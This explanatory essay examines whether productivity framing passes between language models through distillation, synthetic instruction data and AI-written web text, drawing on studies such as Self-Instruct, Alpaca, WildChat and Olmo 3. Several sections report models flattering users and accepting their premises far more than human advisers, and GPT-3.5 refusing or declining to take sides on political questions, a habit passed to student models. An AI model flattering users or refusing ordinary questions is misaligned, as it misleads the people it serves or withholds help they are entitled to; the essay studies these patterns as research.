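# How distillation, synthetic data and AI-written web text may spread productivity framing between language models

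## Productivity framing and the routes by which one model's text trains another

A language model learns to write from examples, and many of those examples now come from other language models. Developers use such text because it is cheap and easy to shape to a purpose, but it may also pass on habits that nobody chose. One of these may be the habit of equating success with working well, which includes setting goals, building routines and getting more done. If the first popular chatbots leaned towards that view, and later developers trained models on what those chatbots wrote, the view could have spread from company to company.

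Suppose someone asks an assistant, "How do I make this year a success?" One answer might be to pick a few goals, split each into weekly targets, get up an hour earlier and review their progress every Sunday. Another might be to call the friends they have neglected, keep their evenings free and ask themselves what made past years feel worth living. Both answers are reasonable and contain no false statements, but they are based on different ideas of what makes a year successful.

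The two answers have different frames. A frame makes some considerations central to a question and leaves others out. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the best-known account in 1993. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) summarises it as making some aspects of an issue more salient, and so promoting a particular definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. In the answer about goals, the problem is a lack of planning and the remedy is a system. In the answer about friends, the problem is closer to neglect, and no system would fix it. Productivity framing means treating success or a good life mainly as work, achievement, output, efficiency or self-optimisation. An answer can recommend a goal or two without having this frame.

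A frame cannot be tested in the same way as a factual claim. Researchers can test whether people who write down their goals reach more of them, but that kind of test cannot show whether an answer ought to begin with goals. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) applies Entman's point to chatbots, which can influence readers through what they emphasize as well as what they assert. Someone could therefore check every fact in a set of training examples without changing its frame.

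A frame also differs from a style. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2026) gives two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room. The other gives much the same advice at greater length, with headings, numbered steps and bold type. The answers differ in format but mostly share a frame. However, the longer one opens with a stated goal and lists some of its tips under "quick wins", an office phrase, so a researcher who counted such words could mistake a style for a frame.

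How much a model's productivity advice shows about its own framing depends on the user's question. One model answer in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) recommends the Pomodoro Technique, 25 minutes of focused work followed by a five-minute break, but the user had asked "What are some productivity hacks?" Open questions, like the one about a successful year, are more informative because the model supplies the frame.

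### From raw text to an assistant

Developers build an assistant in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge corpus from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert shows that when Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, then drifted into the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar trivia. A base model has no settled way of framing success, and the frame it uses depends heavily on whether it is continuing, for example, a business book or a eulogy.

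Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes the base model and a set of instruction data, meaning requests paired with example answers. Out comes a model that responds to a request in the manner of the examples. The training still consists of predicting the next token. Katherine Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, write the quantity that it reduces as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

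Here *x* is the request, *y<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t* in the example answer, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to that token given the request and the earlier part of the answer. The sum shrinks as the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens in the example answer.

Training on example answers written by another model is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. In an older form, the student matches the teacher's probabilities for each token, but outsiders usually cannot get those, so copying between companies mostly means copying text. The training formula does not separate the useful part of an answer from its slant. If the teacher begins its advice about a good year with the word "goals", training pushes the student towards that word in the same way as it does towards correct spelling.

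Preference optimisation comes next. It starts with the fine-tuned model and sets of answers in which a person or an AI judge has rated some above others. Many developers use these ratings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the assistant to score higher. Other methods train the assistant directly on the rated answers. The resulting assistant tends to give the kind of answer the judges liked. Developers now often add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, which is less obviously relevant to advice about life.

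Lambert notes that SFT works token by token, while preference training compares whole responses and shows the model what to avoid. Preference training therefore teaches the difference between two answers, and a frame they share is not part of that difference. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) prints a pair of answers to "How can I maintain a healthy work-life balance?" The preferred answer starts with realistic goals and then turns to prioritising tasks. The rejected answer gives the same advice as its first strategy, but it also mentions loved ones and good relationships with colleagues, which the preferred answer does not. A judge who saw only these two answers could not reject the productivity framing by choosing either one. One pair is little evidence about preference data in general, but it shows how productivity framing could persist through preference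 training without anyone preferring it.

### Where one model's text enters another's training

Most developers keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo 3 models, which makes it possible to find each route in a real case.

AI-written web pages enter a model's training data at pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The Common Crawl data runs to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, so it could include pages that people published with a chatbot's help and never meant as training material.

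Chatbots also affected which pages the model was trained on. The team trained a classifier to score pages for quality, and its examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations. High-scoring pages could appear up to seven times in the final corpus. A filter like this presumably favours pages that resemble a chatbot's answers, even if a person wrote them. It might also favour self-help prose, but that is a guess.

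Synthetic pretraining text, which developers have a model write or rewrite for training, enters Olmo 3 in a stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues label 20 of the 24 sources in that stage as synthetic, and these make up more than half of the tokens. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, and Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote web pages about mathematics. Most of this material is mathematics, code, reasoning and quiz questions, which give little occasion to express a view of the good life, so its volume is weak evidence that it contains one.

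Copied instruction data enters at SFT. The practice became popular in 2023 with models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. According to Lambert, their developers added machine-written examples to a small number of human ones, in the style of Self-Instruct, and fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA to behave like ChatGPT. The instruction data for Olmo 3's general chat model covers about 2.15 million requests, 302,406 of them from WildChat. Where older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers, the Olmo 3 team replaced them with answers from GPT-4.1. This removed the older models' wording, so their framing could remain in the answers only if GPT-4.1 shared it.

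AI feedback enters at preference optimisation, a stage that used about 260,000 requests for Olmo 3. In many pairs, Ettinger and colleagues counted the answer from a large Qwen3 model as better than one from a tiny model. In others, a GPT model judged the answers. They noticed that AI judges tend to rate longer answers higher, so they limited the difference in length within their chat pairs to 100 tokens. A bias towards goals and routines would be much harder to notice and filter out than a bias towards length, which is easy to measure.

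### Inheritance, amplification and homogenisation

These routes can have three effects, which are easy to confuse. Inheritance means a student model shows a trait because its teacher's text showed it. Amplification means a trait becomes stronger or more common than it was in the text it came from. Homogenisation means different models' answers become more alike.

The example below uses made-up numbers for two models, A and B, from different developers. Each number is how many of a model's 100 answers about success have productivity framing. Each arrow goes from the count before a change in training to the count after it.

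| Case | Frame in the source text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance alone | 60 in 100 (a teacher's answers) | 20 → 35 | 40 → 55 |
| Amplification alone | 30 in 100 (human writing) | 30 → 45 | 30 → 30 |
| Homogenisation alone | 20 in 100 (human writing) | 20 → 20 | 40 → 20 |

In the top row, both models learn from the same teacher and rise by 15. Neither passes the teacher's 60, so there is no amplification. Both move closer to the teacher, but homogenisation always concerns a particular set of models, here A and B, and the gap between them is still 20. In the middle row, neither model has a teacher, and the gap widens because only A's training exaggerates a pattern in human writing. In the bottom row, B's developer switches to human examples with less of the frame in them. A and B end up identical, although neither copied a model and the frame did not grow in either.

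Real cases will usually mix these. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains why inheritance may also bring amplification. Generative models over-represent the most common patterns in their training text, so a student can exaggerate its teacher's social biases, and each further round compounds the effect. Productivity framing might be amplified in the same way if it is the most common frame in the teacher's advice, though this is an inference from other biases.

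How similar models appear also depends on which features one compares. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five developers' chat models had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Yet *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models from different developers often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Much of what the classifier detected was word choice, since shuffling the words of each answer barely reduced its accuracy, so two models can recommend the same morning routine and still be told apart by their wording.

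### What the hypothesis needs

The claim that distillation and AI-written text spread productivity framing has three parts. Early assistants must have used this framing. Their answers must reach a later model's training data through one of these routes and survive filtering with the framing intact. The later model must then use the framing more than it would have without those answers.

The comparison in the last part is the hard one. Suppose an early assistant uses the frame in 60 answers out of 100 and a later model uses it in 55. The similar rates don't show that the later model inherited the frame. If it would have reached 50 without the assistant's text, the route added only five answers, and if it would have reached 55 anyway, the route added nothing. The cleanest way to measure the effect is to train the later model twice, with and without the assistant's text, and keep everything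 else the same.

Another possible explanation is that all these models learned the frame from the same human self-help and business writing. Sun and colleagues note that the training sets of different language models overlap a good deal, often drawing on Common Crawl and Wikipedia. On this account, an early assistant and a later model resemble each other because they were trained on the same human writing, not because either learned from the other's output.

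The best support for the rival explanation comes from experiments on metaphors and other open-ended requests, which did not measure success or achievement. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models at successive stages of training. A model's answers to the same request already read like paraphrases of one another after SFT, and later stages added little. They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand examples, including thirty that taught it the form of a metaphor without using the five test topics. The model still favoured one image for four of the five topics, which suggests that the preference existed before fine-tuning.

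Next they added a single metaphor for each topic. When it used the image the model already favoured, that image's share of the answers rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used an implausible image, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it, and time was still a river in 48 of 100 answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. That seems too strong, because in their follow-up the model adopted the implausible metaphor after five to seven copies were added. A large set of copied instruction data could easily repeat a slant more often than that.

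If frames behave like metaphors, which is uncertain, the two explanations are compatible. Human writing could have put productivity framing into the base model, and a teacher model's answers could then have made it more common. Finding the frame in a base model doesn't prove that it came from human writing, since a recent base model may also have learned from AI-written pages. A base model whose training data ended before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would give a much cleaner baseline.

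## What studies find about success and achievement in model answers

Few studies directly test whether early assistants used productivity framing. Most related studies measure something else, such as the quality of a model's financial advice or how much its relationship advice sounds like therapy, and their results are mixed.

The closest study is *Why do I flake at the last minute?* (2025), an article in *Discourse Studies* that analyses conversations in which people ask chatbots about themselves. The conversations come from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The study finds that they reflect and reproduce neoliberal discourses of emotional regulation and personal responsibility. Such discourses treat people's difficulties as theirs to manage, through better habits and control of their feelings, and play down circumstances such as long working hours.

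Treating a problem as a matter of self-management overlaps with productivity framing, but an answer can do the first without the second. A chatbot helping someone who keeps cancelling plans might suggest a calendar and a rule about replying within a day, or it might suggest that they notice what they feel just before they cancel. Both answers treat the problem as one of self-management, but only the first has much to do with efficiency. Some of this discourse can also come from the user, since a question like "Why do I flake" already places the cause in the person asking. Finding the discourse in these chats doesn't show how common it is, or whether human advisers would use it less.

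The article's choice of conversations makes it relevant to later models, because Olmo 3's fine-tuning data includes requests from WildChat, along with any framing users put into them.

### Money, meaning and faith

A benchmark of advice about living well seems at first to give stronger evidence. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) put 1,229 questions to 28 models from eight developers. Their Flourishing AI Benchmark covers seven dimensions of a good life. Six come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, and the team added faith. All 28 models scored higher for finance than for meaning, and higher for meaning than for faith, with averages of 81, 56 and 35 out of 100.

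It would be easy to read this as a preference for money over meaning. However, the scores measure how good an answer is by the team's standards, not how often a model brings money up. Each dimension's score combines three parts:

$$S = \sqrt[3]{O \times F \times T}$$

*O* is the percentage of correct answers to questions with a fixed answer. *F* is an AI judge's average mark for free-text advice on that dimension. *T* is the average mark on that dimension for answers to questions about something else, counting only answers the judge considers relevant to the dimension. Because the parts are multiplied, a low one reduces the score more than it would reduce an ordinary average. OpenAI's o3, for instance, got 74, 43 and 25 for faith, which gives a score of 43 instead of 47.

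The averages for all the models look quite different once the parts are separate:

| Dimension | Combined | Fixed-answer questions (*O*) | Free-text advice (*F*) | Answers on other topics (*T*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 81 | 90 | 79 | 77 |
| Health | 72 | 60 | 86 | 76 |
| Relationships | 67 | 51 | 83 | 73 |
| Happiness | 65 | 88 | 54 | 58 |
| Character | 58 | 32 | 87 | 84 |
| Meaning | 56 | 49 | 58 | 62 |
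| Faith | 35 | 53 | 39 | 21 |

Finance ranks first overall because the models did well on its fixed-answer questions. There were only about 35 of them, taken from a personal finance quiz and other teaching materials. The questions on meaning came from a philosophy test, and those on character asked models to judge pairs of moral scenarios. GPT-4o mini got 6% of the character questions right, although guessing among the four options would have scored about 25%. Its free-text advice on character scored 85, so the low score probably has more to do with the test's format than with the model giving little weight to character.

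In free-text advice, which is closer to what people ask chatbots for, character, health and relationships all scored higher than finance, but meaning and faith were still well behind. That gap may partly reflect how the judge awarded marks. Hilliard and colleagues gave the judge 25 yes-or-no questions about each answer, such as "Is the response actionable?" A list of steps easily passes that test, but a thoughtful reply to someone who wonders what their life is for might not, so the rubric could favour the kind of answer that productivity framing produces.

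The finance dimension is also a poor stand-in for success. Its definition covers worry about monthly expenses, food, housing and safety, and none of the seven dimensions covers careers or achievement. A model could give excellent advice on paying rent without treating wealth as the main purpose of life.

The third part of the score comes closest to measuring a frame, because it depends on themes that a model raises when the question is about something else. To calculate it, the team had to count how many answers the judge considered relevant to each dimension. The calculation divides by that count, so a model that mentioned money in every answer could get the same score as one that mentioned it in only ten answers. The count would therefore be more useful here than the score.

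### Self-care, therapy and rest

When people bring personal troubles to a chatbot, the advice often sounds more like a counsellor's than a manager's. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, compared eight models with human advisers on 3,027 personal questions, most of them from Reddit. Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, mainly measures flattery and excessive deference, but they also compared what the advice was about. They used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They did the same for typical phrases on four themes: self-care, professional help, open talk, and breathing and mindfulness. They then calculated how similar each answer was to each theme:

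$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Here *a* is the list for an answer and *b* is the average list for a theme. The result is 1 when the two point in the same direction. On average, the models' answers were closer to all four themes than the human answers were. Among the models, Mistral's were the closest and Google's Gemini was the furthest.

In 53% of cases, the models also suggested only coping, reflecting or talking, and nothing that would change the situation itself. Human advisers did this in 17% of cases. GPT-4o labelled the answers, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators 91% of the time in a sample of 150 answers.

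A larger comparison with newer models found much the same. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, gave 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum to four small or inexpensive models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with no instructions about how to reply. He compared each answer with the highest-voted substantial human comment. The human comments contained about five times as much language urging or permitting action as language affirming the poster's feelings or worth. The models' answers contained about four times as much affirming language as action language. Even on 153 posts where most commenters favoured leaving, typically because of abuse, infidelity or danger, the models recommended leaving about half as often as people did.

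In one post about money, a man who had saved for eight years resented having to pay for a house he would share with his girlfriend, and he wondered whether to break up with her. The top commenter called him selfish and told him, "For you it's all about money." The model thanked him for sharing his feelings and used headings such as "Reflect on Your Priorities". Only the commenter criticized the idea that money should decide the matter, though neither reply recommended ambition.

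The forum's users reward blunt verdicts, and van Nuenen chose it for that reason, so the gap is probably wider than it would be in a comparison with advice from friends. The choice of topics is a bigger problem for this report, because relationship troubles give a model little reason to talk about productivity. Cheng and colleagues kept questions about relationships, emotional fatigue, loneliness, existential dilemmas and personal growth, but removed some practical questions, including those about sleep schedules, where one might expect a chatbot to recommend a morning routine.

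They also had no theme for goals or planning, so their comparison cannot show whether the models' answers were closer to that kind of advice as well, though they quite possibly were. When one user asked how to have a successful relationship after partners had cheated on him, GPT-4o's list of suggestions included therapy and self-care, but also "Set Small Goals". Long lists of suggestions can draw on several frames at once, so it is risky to conclude that one frame is missing because another is present.

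In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) had people from China, India, Iran and the United States read plots of films from their own countries and write down the social norms they saw. The researchers then asked GPT-4o to rate its agreement with some of these norms from 1 to 5, thirty times each. When no culture was specified, it strongly agreed that "It is bad to work all of the time". When answering as a Chinese person, it mostly disagreed, although the Chinese participants moderately agreed. The model apparently associated overwork with China and did not endorse it by default.

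Across a sample of norms on many subjects, GPT-4o's default ratings were closest to those it gave in the role of an American. The average distance from the default ratings was 0.12 for the American role and 0.33 for the Chinese role, where 0 means identical. Because the comparison is with GPT-4o's portrayal of Americans, it is only indirect evidence that the model's answers reflect American attitudes to work.

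The rating counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which chatbots tell people to work more, but it is weaker evidence against subtler versions. Plenty of productivity advice warns against overwork because tired people get less done, and self-care advice can have the same purpose. An answer that recommends an evening off "so you come back sharper" treats rest as a way to increase output, while one that recommends it because evenings are pleasant does not. Counting mentions of rest would not distinguish between them.

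The therapeutic advice is also consistent with the *Discourse Studies* article, because breathing exercises and journaling are forms of emotional regulation that leave the problem with the individual. The evidence so far is therefore stronger for the broad claim that chatbots often turn troubles into self-management than for the narrower claim that they define success as achievement.

### Frames that came with the request

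A model may use a frame because the user did. In the ELEPHANT comparison, models accepted the assumptions behind a question in 90% of cases, while human advisers did so in 60%. When someone asked how to become more fearless after several bad falls on a longboard, GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence, while a human adviser replied that fear was a valuable friend. If models treat questions about success in the same way, people who ask how to get more done will usually get advice on doing so, and few answers will discuss their reasons for wanting to.

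*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's answer that rejects productivity as a measure of self-worth. The answer shows that a model can argue explicitly against the productivity frame. But the user had asked how to stop measuring their worth that way, so the answer is weak evidence of what the model would have said unprompted.

In an experiment on personal goals, the researchers supplied part of the framing. For *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to each write at least 100 words reflecting on the past year. The questions did not mention goals. One asked about the year's most significant moments. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group wrote three goals each, based on their reflections. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the goals from the participants'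 reflections, and the participants retyped them word for word.

All the goals had to be "SMART" (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound), an acronym from a 1981 article about how to write management objectives. Even if someone had written about a bereavement or a new friendship, GPT-5.2 would have had to turn it into three measurable targets with deadlines. The goals therefore don't show what it would have suggested without this requirement.

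An AI judge rated GPT-5.2's goals higher than people's on the SMART criteria, with averages of 4.69 and 3.70 out of 5. Human raters found a similar gap in a sample of 90 goals. The model's goals also varied much less in how well they met the criteria. These differences might reflect a leaning towards measurable targets, but they could equally mean that the model follows formatting instructions more closely than people do.

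Participants were less attached to their goals when GPT-5.2 wrote them. When asked whether a goal reflected what they truly wanted, they rated the model's goals 4.92 out of 7 on average, while people who had written their own rated them 6.30. Among the 332 participants who returned two weeks later, 72.8% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two of the three, compared with 46.6% of those given the model's goals. Chi and colleagues estimate that a weaker sense of ownership explained about a third of the effect on action. An assistant that turns people's reflections into well-formed goals may therefore fail even by the standards of productivity, at least when it does all the writing.

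### Achievement in value surveys

Other studies use value surveys to measure what a model says it cares about. Many of these surveys draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024) gives his definition of achievement as "the personal pursuit of success, demonstrating competence according to social standards." The other values include benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and self-direction (independent thought and choice). If a model consistently ranked achievement above both, that would give the hypothesis some support, while ranking it well below benevolence would count against the hypothesis.

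Such a ranking for models from 2025 and 2026 would be useful, but it would not show how they give advice. Liu and colleagues object that models have no consistent persona, so the values in their survey answers may not be the ones they apply to a concrete situation. The categories also don't isolate productivity framing. "Choose your own goals and track them every week" is typical productivity advice, but it could count as self-direction. One model's ranking might not hold for another developer's models. A reward model could also score agency (individual goals and ability) above communion (relationships and care) without this showing clearly in the assistant's survey answers.

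Studying ordinary answers avoids some of these problems. Han and colleagues collected 26,334 opening requests from real chatbot conversations and had GPT-4o-mini label whether a model's answers expressed each of Schwartz's values. They used the labels to locate patterns inside the models that correspond to each value, and showed that strengthening those patterns changed which values the models expressed. Researchers could also use the labels to count how many answers express achievement when nobody has asked for it. That count would cover only achievement as a value, which is narrower than productivity framing.

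Labels for values such as achievement have to depend on a text's meaning, because individual words can mislead. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* discusses a text whose author is pleased by a teacher's praise and hopes to do well in an exam. A dictionary-based method missed the achievement in this text, though it picked out the word "goal", which referred to the child at the next desk.

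### The missing measurement

None of these studies combines open questions about success, answers coded by frame, and human answers to the same questions. Without all three, it is hard to say whether assistants use productivity framing more than people do.

The questions would need to let respondents choose the frame, as in "How do I make this year a success?", rather than ask about output directly, as in "How do I get more done?" People's answers would need to be about as long as the models', since longer answers have more room to mention goals. Coders who did not know the source of each answer would record its main frame separately from whether it mentioned goals. They would also need a rule for cases like the evening off, where the same advice can serve either output or enjoyment.

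About 400 independent answers each from models and people would usually be enough to detect a difference if the true rates were 60% for models and 50% for people. The answers should come from many questions and many people, because repeated answers from one model to the same question tend to be similar.

Some of the material for such a study already exists. The practical questions that Cheng and colleagues removed would be a good addition to the open questions, and the reflections that Chi and colleagues collected would suit a version in which a model and a human adviser each suggest what to do next without being asked for goals. Including an early assistant such as GPT-3.5 would be especially important, because if its answers used productivity framing no more often than human answers did, later models could not have inherited an unusual leaning from it.

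## Instruction data copied from other companies' assistants

Instruction data was the most direct way for GPT-3.5's framing of success, whatever it was, to pass from its answers into another company's model. In 2022, researchers worked out how to produce such data in bulk, at first without copying from anyone else's assistant.

### How 175 tasks became 52,000

In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) set out to make OpenAI's base model GPT-3 follow instructions without paying people to write thousands of examples. They and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one example of how to carry it out, and GPT-3 generated nearly all the rest of the data.

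To generate new instructions, a program randomly picked eight existing ones, usually six written by people and two by GPT-3, and listed them under the words "Come up with a series of tasks". GPT-3 then continued the list from number nine.

GPT-3 then classified each new instruction by whether it called for a choice among fixed labels, such as "positive" and "negative". If it didn't, GPT-3 wrote an input where the task needed one, followed by an answer. For tasks with labels, it wrote the label first and then an input to fit, because writing the input first produced too many examples of one label. In a task about spotting grammar mistakes, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences. The researchers could fix this because such a task has only a few possible labels. Advice about life has no short list of possible frames, so any frame GPT-3 favored by default would have stayed overrepresented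 in the data.

Finally, filters removed duplicates, requests that mentioned images or graphs, and answers that only repeated the input. A new instruction also had to score below 0.7 for overlap in wording with every instruction already in the pool. The score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. This rule made the requests more varied but did little to vary the advice. "How do I make this year a success?" and "What habits help new managers thrive?" share no words, so both would pass even if both answers began with setting goals.

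The process cost about $600 and produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and judged 58% of the answers acceptable. Despite the errors, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on a benchmark of standard language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written examples, scored 40.8.

Fine-tuning minimises the loss given earlier for a single answer, averaged over the whole dataset:

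$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the negative log probability that the model, with parameters *θ*, gives to a whole example answer, averaged over the dataset *D*.

A simplified case shows what this does to a frame. Suppose that a share *q* of the example answers about success have productivity framing, and that the model uses the frame with probability *p*. If nothing else about the answers matters, the loss is

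$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and it is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If 60% of the teacher's answers have the frame, the student does best by using it 60% of the time. The formula therefore favours inheritance without amplification. Real training only approximates this, and where a dataset has few examples about success, the student's answers will depend more on its base model and on examples about neighbouring subjects.

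Wang and colleagues computed the loss on the answers but not the requests. A model trained this way learns how to reply to someone who asks about productivity but gets no direct training in raising the subject.

### What the seed tasks asked for

The seeds reflect what a group of computer scientists thought people might want from a language model. About 30 of the 175 appear in the prompts that Wang and colleagues printed, and a few of these concern work. One is "Given my personality and the job, tell me if I would be suitable". Another is a request for "a better and more professional rephrasing" of a sentence. The closest to self-improvement is "Which exercises are best for reducing belly fat at home?" Most of the others are tasks like sorting lists, converting temperatures or checking facts, and none is about success or how to live.

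A request about work does not have to bring productivity framing with it. One seed asks for an email turning down a job offer and doesn't specify a reason. The person who wrote the sample email mentioned "where I currently am in my career" and having accepted another offer, but could as easily have mentioned an ill parent or a wish to stay near friends. This is a very small example of a human author introducing a career frame into instruction data before a model generated any of it.

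Each seed had roughly a one in 29 chance of appearing in any prompt, so a single researcher's choice could influence thousands of generated tasks. However, many of the new instructions shared little wording with any seed.

Some of GPT-3's own tasks were about work too. One was to write to a friend for advice as a programmer whose manager has asked them to stay late every day to finish a project. In GPT-3's email, the programmer writes, "I don't think I can do that because I have other commitments." In a dialogue GPT-3 wrote for another task, someone turns down a trip to the beach, saying "I think I need some rest", and the friend eventually accepts this. Neither example treats output as what matters most. Wang and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the data's range, so the examples don't show how often GPT-3 wrote the opposite.

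The answers were also short, averaging 19 words. That is enough for "Set clear goals and review them weekly", but rarely enough for a second way of looking at the question. A dataset of such answers could teach a model which idea to put first without showing it many alternatives.

The paper also contains 252 instructions built around uses such as email, social media and productivity tools, including a request for a ticket in the project-tracking software Jira. The team wrote these to evaluate the finished models and did not train on them, so they don't show that early instruction data was full of office work.

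One of these test items is a request for the pros and cons of letting staff work remotely. The human reference answer starts its list of advantages with less stressful commutes and higher productivity. The fine-tuned GPT-3 listed savings on commuting and more time with family, and put lower productivity among the drawbacks. A single pair proves very little, but it illustrates that human writing isn't a neutral baseline for productivity framing.

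### Alpaca and WildChat

In *Self-Instruct*, GPT-3 was both teacher and student, so any leaning towards productivity in the data would have come from the human text GPT-3 had learned from or from the seed tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried having a later version of InstructGPT rewrite all the answers. GPT-3 did 10% better in human ratings after training on these, and they described this method as a form of distillation.

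Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford project, used the same idea with a different student model. According to *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), the process again began with 175 human-written pairs. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the InstructGPT model that had rewritten the answers for Wang and colleagues, then wrote both the new instructions and the answers, about 52,000 pairs in all. OpenAI had already trained this model to follow instructions, so models trained on Alpaca's data could pick up habits from that training as well as from human writing.

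Unlike Alpaca, WildChat contains requests that people typed into a chatbot for their own reasons, along with the chatbot's replies. It therefore includes subjects that a team inventing useful tasks might never think of, such as the personal troubles in which the *Discourse Studies* article found a language of self-management. So it seems more likely than Alpaca to contain life advice, though nobody appears to have counted the advice in either dataset.

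### An experiment with two datasets

Bhatia and colleagues tested how far such datasets change the positions a model takes. They fine-tuned four base models, two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, on either Alpaca or the English part of WildChat, and saved copies during training.

They then put 550 questions to every copy. The questions came from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, and covered 11 topics with 50 questions each. One was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and two of the researchers agreed with its classifications in 92% of a sample of 100. Averaging these estimates gives a model's stance on a topic. The measure of change is a simple difference:

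$$M_s = v_{\text{after}}(s) - v_{\text{before}}(s)$$

Here *v(s)* is the average probability of stance *s* (support, neutral or oppose). A value of 0.38 for neutral means the neutral share rose by 38 percentage points.

That is what happened to the smaller Llama model on immigration when it trained on WildChat. With Alpaca, the neutral share rose by only 0.01, while support rose by 0.15. The three shares add up to one, so opposition must have fallen by about 0.16. The same base model moved in different directions depending on whose answers it copied, although neither dataset's creators set out to teach a view on immigration.

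The shifts match the instruction data. Bhatia and colleagues also classified the examples in each dataset that resembled their questions, and found that 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples they examined, 62% were refusals or close to it, and the rest were balanced discussions. They attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, which had a reputation for declining to take sides, a habit many users disliked. This is one of the clearest cases in the literature of one model inheriting another's habit.

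WildChat supplied more than five times as many examples as Alpaca, but dataset size probably doesn't explain the difference. The neutral share was close to its peak after 9% of the WildChat run, or roughly 540 updates to the model. The whole Alpaca run had about 1,100 updates, which was enough to produce a shift of that size.

Separating the teacher's influence from that of the requests is harder. WildChat and Alpaca differ in both, and people arguing with a chatbot about politics may get more refusals than a program asking for lists and summaries. A better test would be to train copies of one base model on two teachers' answers to the same requests. The Olmo 3 team had much of the material for this, since it replaced the older answers to WildChat requests with GPT-4.1's. Comparing models trained on the old and new answers would show how much of the framing came from the teacher.

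None of the 11 topics is success or achievement. The closest topic, "Work and Attitudes", covers work-life balance and fair labour rights. Bhatia and colleagues report that the contrast between neutral WildChat models and supportive Alpaca models holds across topics, but the fine-tuning figures they give are for immigration. A figure for work would still measure stance rather than framing, because GPT-4o would label an answer "support" whether it presented rest as valuable in itself or as a way to increase output.

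Refusing to discuss immigration also differs from giving advice about a good year, which GPT-3.5 had little reason to refuse. The experiment makes it more plausible that copied answers can pass on a frame, but it doesn't show which one.

### How much preference training changes afterwards

The instruction data would matter less if later training removed what a student model had copied. Bhatia and colleagues continued training their fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used sets of rated answers, and concluded that this caused "minimal to no value drift". Their figures for UltraFeedback fit this conclusion less well. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the change in support and the second is the change in neutrality. PPO trains a model against a reward model, while DPO and SimPO use the rated answers directly.

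| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05, −0.05 | +0.07, −0.13 | +0.11, −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11, −0.10 | +0.02, −0.12 | +0.18, −0.17 |
| Climate change action | +0.20, −0.18 | +0.01, −0.10 | +0.27, −0.24 |

A rise of 0.27 is not minimal. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18, more than the 0.15 that Bhatia and colleagues cite as evidence of Alpaca's influence. Neutrality also fell in all nine cases, by 0.13 on average, so the changes don't look like random noise. The figures support a weaker conclusion, that preference training usually moved stances less than WildChat did, but sometimes as much as Alpaca did.

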